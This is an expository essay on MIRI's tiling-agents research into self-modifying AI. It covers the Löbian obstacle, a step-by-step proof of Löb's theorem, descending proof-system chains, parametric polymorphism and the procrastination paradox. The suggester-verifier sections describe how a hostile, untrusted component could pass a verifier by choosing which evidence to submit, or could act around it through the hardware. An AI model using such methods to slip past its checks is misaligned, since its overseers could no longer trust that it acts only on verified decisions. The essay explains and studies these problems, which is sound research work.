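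Yudkowsky claimed that a cleanly designed AI could make a billion upgrades in a row with deterministic guarantees. Fong, a reader, objected that the upgrades might at most come with probabilistic guarantees, and that even these would require a very orderly environment. A chip is such an environment, so Yudkowsky's argument partly answers the objection. But an upgrade is supposed to make the AI better at acting in the world, and a proof about the chip may not show that the upgrade does this.

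The argument also depends heavily on the risks being independent, which other critics questioned. If each rewrite makes the AI better at checking the next one, the risks might shrink quickly. For example, if the first rewrite carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many rewrites there are. A later version might also repair an earlier mistake. Yudkowsky's distinction between beliefs and goals matters here, because a version whose goals have changed has no reason to change them back. His argument is therefore fairly strong for errors that affect goals and much weaker for ordinary bugs.

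Steinhardt thought that Yudkowsky underrated statistics. Statisticians can have extreme confidence in an estimate without an extreme number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality implies that 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong. However, an estimate that is almost certainly within 0.01 of the truth does not show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100 billion. Engineers would also need to know how the system's structure connects what they measured to the failures they fear. Steinhardt suggested that if a system has enough structure for strong proofs about its rewrites, it should also have structure that statisticians can use. This seems reasonable, but he didn't describe a test of this kind for a self-modifying AI.

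### A precise difficulty to work on

MIRI modelled its agents in formal logic, although Yudkowsky himself thought it fitted the real world badly. He defended this as a way to begin research on a difficult question. When he circulated a draft of the tiling paper in 2013, he explained that it was meant to turn a vague worry about self-modification into a problem exact enough that researchers could tell whether a proposed solution worked. He denied that it was meant to show that the Löbian obstacle would block AI, or that its formalism would suit a real AI.

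Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the idea with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which the machine follows every branch of the tree of possible games to its end and works backwards to find the best move. The tree is far too large for any computer to search completely, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that confidence in any practical shortcut would be quite difficult to justify without the idea of the tree. Yudkowsky made the same point about the tiling paper. He argued that if people can't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power, they are confused about chess. He suspected that people were confused about self-modification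 in the same way, though he could not be certain the two cases were alike.

Logic was a convenient place to start because logicians already had tools for describing systems that reason about themselves. Soares and Fallenstein also note that engineers often use formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software. An AI might likewise use logic for its most dangerous rewrites, even if it used probabilities for almost everything else.

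MIRI also had practical motives. It limited its agenda to problems that researchers could make progress on immediately and that few other people were studying. It left out program verification for this reason, although Soares and Fallenstein called it absolutely crucial. Muehlhauser said that technical research attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research did and got more attention from academics. He also recalled that very talented people had asked him where to start, then gone back to machine learning or finance because MIRI had no written agenda.

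These motives explain MIRI's choice but are not evidence that the problem matters. One critic asked why MIRI's model was more likely to help people build safe AI than treating a self-improving AI as if it were the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky was evidently open to other starting points, since he answered that he would be interested in a paper showing how one economy could build another while the prices of the most basic goods stayed fixed. Shannon knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning, but nobody had a comparable description of a self-improving AI, so it was less clear that an ideal solution would lead to practical ones.

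### The debate over relevance

Several critics argued in 2013 that the problem was an artefact of MIRI's assumptions. A graduate student pointed out that almost any form of learning is self-modification, so existing AI programs modify themselves all the time. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only an agent that deliberately edits its own low-level algorithms, and he offered the made-up word "fzoom" to anyone who disliked his use of the term. A spam filter that updates its word counts is learning, but it is still running the program its designers studied. The distinction is less clear for neural networks, because the training algorithm stays the same while training changes the weights, which encode the decision procedure.

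Another objection was that evolution produced humans, who reason about themselves fairly well, without solving any problem in mathematical logic. MIRI's defenders answered that evolution did not need a very reliable solution. Humans can't edit their own brains, so their minds have never had to survive a long series of rewrites. In the strategy conversation, Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification that runs from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine, and Steinhardt accepted this. But Steinhardt thought the brain's robustness was instructive, because no single part makes the decisions and the rest keeps working if one part is removed. Yudkowsky agreed that brains cope well with the kinds of variation they evolved to handle, but he expected superintelligence to bring changes of a different kind.

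Benya Fallenstein tried to locate the disagreement with a thought experiment. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent without changing its values. It considers billions of mostly small changes to itself and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which ones are safe. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and so did not make a billion of them. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for it to become confident enough in most of the changes. Fallenstein would have considered the Löbian obstacle less important in practice if given a convincing argument that ordinary reasoning would be enough.

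Steinhardt did not offer such an argument, because he didn't think emulations were the main point of disagreement. He mainly objected that MIRI's case was very abstract. MIRI had given no concrete example of a system that runs into the obstacle, and his experience in AI and program verification suggested that it would not arise. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that run into it but not a realistic one, because nobody knew how to write down any general AI that operates in the real world.

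They found one clear disagreement, over whether the existence of human reasoning makes it likely that some similar method is safe enough for self-modification and avoids the obstacle. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that it does. Fallenstein thought such a method was possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find one without looking for it. Neither had direct evidence, and the thought experiment leaves out some precautions. For example, the emulation could keep an unmodified copy of itself to judge each new version and restore the old one if something went wrong. This would work only while the copy could understand the new versions well enough to judge them.

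Critics also said that real agents will not rely on proofs, so limits on proof will not matter to them. One defender of MIRI's work replied that using probabilities weakens the impossibility results, but that researchers still had no proof that an agent could trust its own rewrites. Soares and Fallenstein reported in their agenda that many of the logical obstacles carry over to early systems that assign probabilities to logical statements. This is some evidence that the problem is not confined to proofs, although later systems of that kind might avoid it.

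Steinhardt doubted that an AI would need to prove its rewrites safe, but he thought it could do so without running into the obstacle. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs despite Rice's theorem, and an AI could choose successors that are easy to reason about. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever the successor might move the world from a state in the first to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads to a group that contains a disaster, the successor can never cause one. A computer can always check this, because the diagram is finite. The check sometimes rejects a safe successor, because the diagram may contain paths that the successor could never follow.

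Fallenstein thought the difficulty was how to reason about a long line of successors, and agreed that it was not Rice's theorem. The people who build the first AI cannot check the millionth one in detail, because its predecessor will have designed it using principles they do not understand. They have to argue that it will be safe because its predecessor builds only safe AIs, that the predecessor does so because of the AI that built it, and so on back to the first. The first AI is also less intelligent than its distant successors, so it has to reason about them in the same general way. The simplest version is that a successor will do only what it has proved to be safe, so what it does will be safe. This assumes that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents an AI from proving that if its successor uses the same formal system.

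## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot simply prove its successor safe

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, which Yudkowsky released as an unreviewed draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derived the obstacle again for a slightly different kind of agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. In both versions, an agent set up in the obvious way to act only on proofs can approve only successors that use weaker mathematics than its own.

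The two registers can show where the obstacle comes from. Suppose there are two agents, A1 and A0. The environment announces a sum and a product, and the agent in charge either writes a pair of numbers or leaves the registers at 0. As before, a right pair earns $20, a wrong pair loses $1,000 and leaving the registers at 0 earns $0. An action is good if it writes a right pair or leaves the registers at 0. A1 takes an action only if it has a proof, in its own formal system, that the action is good. A0 follows the same rule with its own formal system, but it finds proofs faster.

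Before the next announcement, A1 could build A0 and hand it the registers. A1's rule covers this action too, so A1 must first prove that building A0 is good, which means proving that everything A0 then does with the registers will be good.

### What A1 can learn by reading A0

A1 can try to prove this in three lines. The symbol □₀ means "A0's formal system proves that".

1. For every action b: A0 takes b → □₀(b is good).
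2. For every action b: □₀(b is good) → b is good.
3. Therefore, for every action b: A0 takes b → b is good.

A1 establishes line 1 by inspecting A0's program. It finds that only one instruction writes to the registers, and that A0 reaches this instruction only after a routine has checked and accepted a proof. Fallenstein and Soares justify the same step in their own derivation with the words "by inspecting the source code". This step requires a readable successor. If A0 were a neural network wired directly to the registers, A1 probably could not establish line 1, however strong its mathematics was, and the argument would stop there.

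A1 only has to understand A0's proof checker and the path from it to the registers. Line 1 holds as long as A1 can prove it, even though engineers may be unable to follow A0's program. Successive agents could therefore become unreadable to people while each still had a proof about the next.

Line 2 is the soundness schema for A0's system, applied to statements about actions. A1 cannot get it by reading A0's program, because the program shows which axioms A0 uses but not whether everything that follows from them is true.

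The original register agent didn't need line 2, because its check added and multiplied the two numbers instead of looking for a proof about them. PA can prove that a correct multiplication routine gives correct answers, so an agent that reasons in PA can approve a successor with this kind of check, which can approve another, and so on forever. The obstacle appears only when an agent accepts a proof in place of a direct test. Designers would still want agents that can accept proofs, because most goals can't be tested directly. For example, no routine can calculate in a few steps whether a new planning program will ever cause a disaster, but it may be possible to prove that the program won't. The register example doesn't require proofs and is used here only because it is small.

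### The Vingean principle

A1 might try to avoid line 2 by working out exactly what A0 will do. If it knew that A0 would answer a particular puzzle with 2 and 6, it could check the arithmetic itself. It could also check any particular proof that A0 produced. If both agents use the same formal system, a proof for A0 is also a proof for A1, so A1 can accept the conclusion without a general belief that the system is sound.

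But A1 has to decide before the announcement, when there is no particular proof to check. It could simulate A0 on every possible puzzle. With eight binary digits in each register, there are 32,896 solvable puzzles, which is manageable, but with 64 digits there are about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Even with eight digits, simulating A0 takes about as much computation as running it, and A1 would end up with a list of all the answers, so it would no longer need A0.

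The Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, says that an agent cannot foresee the exact actions of a successor smarter than itself, so it has to reason about them in general terms. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning.

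In the theory of tiling agents, the principle becomes a rule for writing proofs that lets the earlier agent mention its successor's actions only inside a phrase such as "for every action b", as in the three lines above. Arbital adds that an agent can face the same problem without building a successor. A chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot know what those thoughts will be, but must expect them to help win the game.

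### Löb's theorem

A1 therefore needs line 2 in its general form. Suppose that A1 and A0 both reason in PA, and let b be the action of writing 3 and 5 when the announced sum is 8 and the product is 12. PA can prove that b is not good, since 3 times 5 is 15. For b, line 2 amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A1 might hope to prove line 2 for sensible actions and leave out the absurd ones. Löb's theorem shows that this would not help. It says that if a system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. With □φ for "T proves φ", this is

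if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can therefore prove a statement in its own soundness schema only when it can prove φ without the schema. A1 can prove line 2 for writing 2 and 6, but only because it can prove directly that 2 and 6 solve the puzzle. A1 cannot use line 2 for an action that it has not already proved to be good.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts, which hold for PA and for any stronger system of the usual kind:

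- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A machine can check a proof line by line, and T can reproduce the machine's calculation.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them to make a proof of ψ, and T can prove that this works.
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can itself carry out the reasoning behind (a).

It also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. For any φ, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ":

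T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ)

Suppose T proved L. Since L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", T would also prove that statement. By (c), T would prove that it proves L, and so it would prove φ. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves that if L is provable, then φ is provable. Now suppose T also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Then T proves "if L is provable, then φ". This statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore T also proves φ, as shown above.

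T can prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → □□L, by (c).
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, by assumption.
7. □L → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, from line 7 and the construction of L.
9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof works for any sentence φ. For example, if T proves line 6 when φ is "3 times 5 is 12", then T proves that 3 times 5 is 12.

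If designers added the missing trust as an axiom, the system would prove every sentence, including that 3 and 5 solve the puzzle. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system can be constructed to contain the soundness schema for itself, but Löb's theorem then applies to every sentence, so the system proves them all.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a note by Patrick LaVictoire, explains why Löb's theorem (1955) appears in so many of the institute's papers. The theorem is a simple example of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. In the registers, A1 encounters this self-reference because it has to reason about A0's future proofs.

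### Why the successor's mathematics must be weaker

A1 could avoid Löb's theorem if A0 used a different formal system, but a stronger one would not help. Suppose A1 can prove that A0's system proves everything A1's system does. If A1 could also prove that A0's system is sound, it could prove its own system sound, and by Löb's theorem A1's system would again be inconsistent. In this straightforward setup, A1 can trust A0 only if A1's system is stronger than A0's.

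If A1 cannot prove line 2, it refuses to build the successor, so the designers' original safety guarantee still holds. But A1 also turns down rewrites that are obviously safe, including one that would move an exact copy of its program to a faster chip.

People can approve A1 by reading its program, seeing that it acts only on valid proofs, and concluding that its actions will be good because they believe its formal system is sound. A1 can read the same program in its copy but cannot use the same argument to approve it. Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent to be able to justify a successor in the same way that its designers had justified the agent.

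People conclude that A1 is safe by assuming that PA is sound, an assumption that PA does not contain. A machine can make the same assumption if its designers add it as an axiom, so this doesn't show that people have some insight into mathematics that machines lack. With the added axiom, the machine's system is stronger than PA, and the machine can trust successors that use PA.

### From PA+3 down to PA

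Let PA+1 be PA plus the soundness schema for PA. Here the schema states, for each formula φ and every number n, that if PA proves φ is true of n, then φ is true of n. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the soundness schema for PA+1, and PA+3 is built from PA+2 in the same way. None of these systems contains its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not make them inconsistent. If PA is sound, all of these systems are sound too.

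If A1 reasons in PA+1 and A0 in PA, line 2 follows from A1's axioms. A1 can then combine line 2 with what it learned by reading A0 to get the proof it was looking for.

A longer line of agents could start with A3:

1. A3 reasons in PA+3 and builds A2, which reasons in PA+2.
2. A2 builds A1, which reasons in PA+1.
3. A1 builds A0, which reasons in PA.
4. A0 cannot use this argument to build another agent that acts on proofs in PA.

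A3 doesn't have to examine the designs of A1 and A0, which may not exist yet. It knows that A2 will build another agent only after proving in PA+2 that doing so is good, where "good" covers everything the new agent goes on to do. Since A3 can prove that PA+2 is sound, its approval of A2 extends to A1 and A0. MIRI was looking for this kind of inherited guarantee, but here it lasts for only three rewrites.

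Fallenstein and Soares describe the same kind of chain built on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times. They do not find this very satisfactory, but they think it might lead to something better.

The agents in such a chain also lose some mathematical ability with each rewrite. A well-known example involves the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut. The monster eventually dies, whatever order the player cuts the heads in. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove it for all heights. PA+1 can, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height and that whatever PA proves about a height is true. If A1's work depended on the general theorem, its successor would be unable to prove that theorem.

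This loss would hardly matter for most engineering, since few practical problems require anything stronger than PA. The limit on the number of rewrites looks more serious, but designers could start with a very long chain. An agent that began with PA+1,000,000,000 could rewrite itself a billion times, the number of upgrades Yudkowsky had in mind when he argued for proofs.

But an agent might use up a billion levels faster than this suggests. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which program it runs next. Keeping its current program is one option, and the agent has to justify it in the same way as a rewrite. To continue unchanged, an agent that reasons in PA+7 would have to trust its own later proofs in PA+7, which Löb's theorem prevents. So it must move down a level every time it makes a decision that leaves a proof-based version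 of itself running. If it made a thousand such decisions a second, a billion levels would last less than 12 days.

### Infinite ordinals

If every finite starting level runs out, designers might start at an infinite one. Ordinals continue past the counting numbers, beginning with the first infinite ordinal, ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The system PA+ω contains the axioms of PA+n for every finite n. It can prove that PA+5, PA+1,000,000 or any other system at a finite level is sound.

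An agent that reasons in PA+ω therefore has an unlimited choice of successors, but each one it can trust in this way uses PA+n for some finite n. If it chooses PA+1,000,000, there can be a million more rewrites after that one. A larger n would allow more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

Starting from a higher ordinal only postpones that choice. A chain might run through PA+(ω + 2), PA+(ω + 1) and PA+ω, but the next system has to be PA+n for some finite n. A descending chain from any ordinal must eventually end, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and a sequence that went down forever would not have one.

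An endless chain of successors therefore cannot work by having each agent use a weaker proof system than the last. Proposals for avoiding the obstacle change something else, such as what each agent must believe about its successor's proofs.

### The Gödel machine again

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem. To rewrite itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms, it has to show that the new machine's proofs are reliable, but it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. It could avoid the problem by rewriting itself only into machines with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

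The machine can also have trouble evaluating the option of carrying on with its current program. To switch, it must prove that the new program is strictly better than carrying on. If it carries on, it will still be a Gödel machine with the same axioms, and it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it might later find a "proof" in favour of any program at all, and that program could happen to be the best possible one. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that switching now is strictly better.

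The rewrite in the earlier example avoided both problems. The new program had no proof searcher, so the machine did not have to rely on any future proofs. There was also a known limit of $20 per puzzle on what any program could earn, which limited what the machine could gain by waiting. A Gödel machine can therefore make some useful rewrites, but the obstacle applies to those that would leave it able to keep improving itself by proof.

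### Suggester and verifier

Like the original register agent, the agents in these arguments have two parts, a suggester that proposes actions and a verifier that decides whether to allow them. The suggester may work by any method, including one that nobody understands. It submits a proof with each proposal, and the verifier blocks the action if the proof contains a mistake.

A short program can check even a proof that was hard to find, so designers can reason about an agent whose suggester is unreadable. They need to understand the verifier and know that the suggester can affect the world only through it. A poor, broken or even hostile suggester can waste time, but it cannot make the agent act without a valid proof.

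Fallenstein and Soares's version adds a fallback policy, which is a simple rule for what to do when the suggester fails. If the agent makes an observation o, the suggester must propose an action a and prove that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action),

where EU is expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. The fallback might be to do nothing, which will not solve any important problems but is unlikely to destroy the world. Designers hope that the suggester will find something better, and they don't have to trust it to do so.

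In this model, an agent that wants to build a successor with the same structure needs to prove three things:

- It must be able to calculate the value of building the successor from what the successor will do after each possible observation.
- If the successor always used its own fallback policy, the result must be at least as good as the first agent's fallback action.
- Whatever the successor actually does must be at least as good as the successor's fallback action.

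The second requirement is easy to meet if doing nothing is the fallback for both A1 and A0 and building A0 is free, because both fallbacks are then worth $0. A1 needs the soundness schema for the third requirement. The first two are facts about the environment, so whether an agent can prove them depends on the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that such a proof works in one kind of environment, a certain type of causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which others).

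A verifier protects the agent only from actions that fail the standard for approval. If several actions pass, a hostile suggester can always propose the worst of them, so an agent whose standard is "no worse than doing nothing" may never achieve much.

The suggester might also affect the world without going through the verifier, for example by making the hardware emit radio signals. Fallenstein and Soares allow for failures of this kind by including in their model a probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment will break down, so that the agent's next step is no longer an observation followed by an action. The agent can then account for this risk when it compares actions, but the model does not include a way to estimate it.

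### Why probabilities undermine the verifier

In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky pointed out a deeper limitation. The split between suggester and verifier does not work for agents that maximize expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. Logic is monotonic, which means that new premises never invalidate a proof. Once the verifier has checked a proof that 2 and 6 solve the puzzle, no fact that the suggester left out can change the result. New evidence can change probabilities, however, so a calculation can be correct for the evidence it uses and still lead to a bad decision.

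For example, suppose the agent has to work out which of two equally likely puzzles it faces, and that 2 and 6 solve only one of them. Three sensors each report which puzzle it is, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two report the puzzle that 2 and 6 solve. Given only these two readings, the odds are 81 to 1 that 2 and 6 are right, and writing them gains about $7.56 on average. The third sensor reports the other puzzle, which lowers the odds to 9 to 1, and writing 2 and 6 then loses $82 on average.

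A suggester could submit the calculation based on the first two readings. That calculation is correct, so the verifier would find no mistake in it. If the verifier approved the action, the suggester, an untrusted part of the agent, would have caused the agent to make a bad bet by choosing which evidence to include.

With three sensors, the verifier can require every reading. But a realistic agent might have millions of pieces of evidence that could bear on a decision, and the verifier would have to judge whether the suggester had left out anything important. This may be about as hard as working out the answer from scratch. If so, the trusted part of the agent would need to be nearly as intelligent as the rest, and it would be much harder to keep small and readable.

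Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents tile. A probabilistic agent may therefore avoid this obstacle to trusting its successors, but it loses the simplest way of making an unreadable component safe.

### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four requirements for a satisfactory solution to the obstacle. The first is indefinite tiling, which means agents must be able to keep approving successors forever without their mathematics continually getting weaker. The chain from PA+3 to PA fails this requirement.

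They also wanted the agents to have coherent general beliefs. An agent that could trust its successors only because it held some strange belief about another part of mathematics would be unsatisfactory. That belief might never affect its choice of successor, but the agent would use the same mathematics for everything else it did. The systems in the descending chain meet this requirement, because everything they prove is true if PA is sound.

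Reflective trust means an agent can trust its own reasoning as well as its successor's. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that PA is sound, but it cannot prove the same of PA+1. It will therefore approve a weaker agent but refuse an exact copy of itself, even though it has no reason to think its own reasoning is less reliable than the weaker agent's.

The last requirement, naturalistic trust, arises because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. If A1 finds a machine already connected to the registers and can read its program, A1's trust in the machine should not depend on whether A1 built it, became it through a rewrite or came across it by chance. Fallenstein and Soares likewise wanted an agent to see its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment, so that it could use the same methods to judge a small edit and a completely new architecture. An agent in the descending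 chain can do this for any machine that uses weaker mathematics than its own, but it cannot use the same argument to trust a machine that reasons exactly as it does.

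## Logical ways round the obstacle, and what each costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents contains two constructions in which agents can keep approving successors forever. One, by Marcello Herreshoff, gives each agent a slightly different theory from its predecessor's. The other, by Benya Fallenstein, uses a single theory that includes an unspecified number. Both get past Löb's theorem but leave the agents with odd mathematical beliefs.

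### Theories that descend forever

A chain of agents that starts at PA+3 stops at PA, and starting at an infinite ordinal only delays the end. In Herreshoff's infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each theory contains PA and proves that the next one is sound, so the chain can continue forever without any agent's mathematics becoming weaker than PA.

The construction attaches a condition to the trust. The condition has to be true of every number, and the theories must be able to prove it for each number separately but not for all numbers at once. For example, let ψ(n) be the statement that no number up to n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The theory Tₙ then has the axioms of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

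ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can prove ψ(n) by checking a finite list of numbers. That proof gives Tₙ the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so an agent that reasons in Tₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let C be the statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, which amounts to the consistency of ZFC. Suppose PA proves that all the theories refute C. Then Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ refutes C and, by its extra axiom, that C is false if ψ(n) holds. But C implies ψ(n), so Tₙ proves that C implies its own negation, and therefore refutes C. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that all the theories refute C, then they all do". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they all do.

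The theories are still consistent, because their axioms are true in a nonstandard model of arithmetic, a structure that contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number. In this model, one of the extra numbers, m, encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and the chain of trust ends at m. Tₙ then behaves like PA with m − n levels of soundness added. Because m is infinite, m − n never reaches 0, however many times the agents subtract 1.

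Whether the falsehood matters depends on the agent's goal. If a consistent theory that contains PA proves that a program never writes a wrong pair, then the program never does. A wrong write would be the result of a finite computation, which PA could prove, so the theory would contradict itself. Proofs that something will eventually happen are less reliable. Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually succeed, so an agent that wanted the prize for finding one might start the search and wait forever.

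*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a partial repair that Fallenstein worked out with Paul Christiano. Each theory in the sequence is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and it proves the next theory consistent rather than sound. This is enough for an agent whose goal is to prevent something from ever happening, because a consistent theory's proof that something will never happen is reliable. But consistency gives the agent no general reason to trust a successor's proof that a task will get done.

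Herreshoff's agents meet the requirement of indefinite tiling but not that of coherent general beliefs. They also lack reflective trust, because Tₙ cannot prove its own soundness. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can trust a machine it encounters if that machine reasons in a later theory in the sequence, but it can't trust a machine that reasons in Tₙ, or its own builder.

### The procrastination paradox

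Choosing a different condition would not make Herreshoff's theories sound. The main result in Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a short note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, is a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so they all prove something false about the ordinary numbers.

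The paradox concerns an endless line of agents, one for each day, who want somebody to press a button. It doesn't matter when. Agent n reasons in Tₙ and would rather leave the job to somebody else, so it presses the button only if it cannot find a proof that a later agent will. It reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow, agent n + 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it leaves the button alone, it will have found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
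3. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so a later agent will press it.
4. In either case, somebody will press the button after today.

Agent n therefore does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will. In a nonstandard model, an agent whose number is infinite presses it.

Fallenstein and Soares treated the Löbian obstacle and endless procrastination as opposite dangers. In their 2014 model, the obvious approaches either don't let an agent justify clearly safe rewrites or let it put off an important task forever. A logic that lets agents trust their successors more may solve the first problem but cause the second.

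Readers of the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that the danger was real. One pointed out that line 4 depends on a chain of reasoning with no starting point, and that somebody will press the button if the universe is finite or if the first agent requires the line of successors to end. Another found the paradox hard to take seriously because many ways of reasoning break down on infinite problems. The reply was that a person immediately sees that passing the job on forever will fail, so a logic that fails to reflect this has not captured how people reason about such cases.

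A deadline or a discount also helps. If pressing the button earns $20 today and the reward falls by 10% a day, anything the agents do from day 73 onwards is worth less than one cent. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which late enough actions hardly matter, and trying to prove that agents with such goals choose well. The post's author was unsure that people's goals are like this, and asked whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

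### Trust for κ steps

Fallenstein's construction, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same theory, T. It consists of PA with a new symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. For every formula φ, T also has the axiom

if T proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that reasons in T can rely on other proofs in T, but it loses one unit of κ each time. Löb's theorem does not make T inconsistent, because the axioms never allow a step from "T proves φ(κ)" to φ(κ).

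The agents then aim for safety over κ rounds. Let Safe(t, n) mean that nobody makes a losing write to the registers during the n rounds that begin with round t. Agent t may take an action only if T proves that the action leads to Safe(t, κ). Suppose it wants to write 2 and 6, which it has checked, and then hand the registers to agent t + 1, which follows the same rule. It can prove the following:

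1. If κ = 0, Safe(t, κ) covers no rounds, so it is true.
2. If κ > 0, agent t + 1 will take an action b only if T proves that b leads to Safe(t + 1, κ).
3. By the extra axiom, b leads to Safe(t + 1, κ − 1).
4. The write in round t is correct, and adding this round to the κ − 1 rounds after it gives Safe(t, κ).

Agent t may therefore go ahead. Agent t + 1 can use the same theory to make the same argument about agent t + 2, and so on without end.

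People can show that T's theorems are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the extra axioms add nothing, so T's theorems are as reliable as PA's. When κ is 1, the extra axioms add only that T's theorems are true of 0, which has just been established. The same step extends the result from 1 to 2, and so on. If T proves Safe(t, κ), the registers are therefore safe for any number of rounds, and so forever.

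The agents themselves cannot reach this conclusion. T cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, since its theorems must hold when κ is 0. An agent may be able to check its own next write directly, but it cannot use its trust in its successor to prove that the registers will be safe for even two rounds. The agent also treats its successor's κ as one less than its own, although both agents use the same symbol in the same theory.

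This oddity limits the trust between agents. Suppose that during round t an assistant reasoning in T reports a proof that some action leads to Safe(t, κ). Agent t can conclude only that the action leads to Safe(t, κ − 1), which is one round short of what the agent needs, so it has to check the proof line by line. By contrast, agent t could accept its successor's proofs because a round passes before the successor acts, which makes up for the lost unit. Parametric polymorphism therefore achieves indefinite tiling with true beliefs, but achieves reflective and naturalistic trust only in a weakened form.

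It also avoids the procrastination paradox. If the goal is that somebody presses the button within κ days of today, an agent has to allow for the possibility that κ is 0, in which case somebody must press it today, so the agent presses it. However, even when the agent would do better to leave the job until tomorrow, trust in tomorrow's agent is not enough to justify the delay.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

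In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of this idea in HOL, a proof checker for higher-order logic that engineers use to verify hardware and software. Their paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, adds the principle that if HOL proves φ, then φ. HOL cannot prove this principle from its own axioms, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume a large cardinal exists, a set big enough for HOL to construct a model of its own logic inside it. Everything HOL proves is true in the model. They then show that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it, so φ is true.

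With one large cardinal, a prover gains one step of trust, much as PA+1 does over PA. Model polymorphism handles an endless line of successors by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and letting a variable range over its levels, as κ ranges over numbers. The agents' beliefs are then true only if sets exist that ZFC cannot prove to exist. Many set theorists accept such sets, and nobody has found a contradiction in the usual assumptions about them, but designers would have to accept their existence without proof.

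The work made the trust step usable in software that people already rely on, but it did not produce an agent that rewrites itself. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy compiled, one reviewer would not count model polymorphism as a contribution of the HOL paper because it had not previously appeared in peer-reviewed work. MIRI replied in comments on the reviews that model polymorphism had been through peer review for an AI conference in 2014, and that MIRI had selected the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover.

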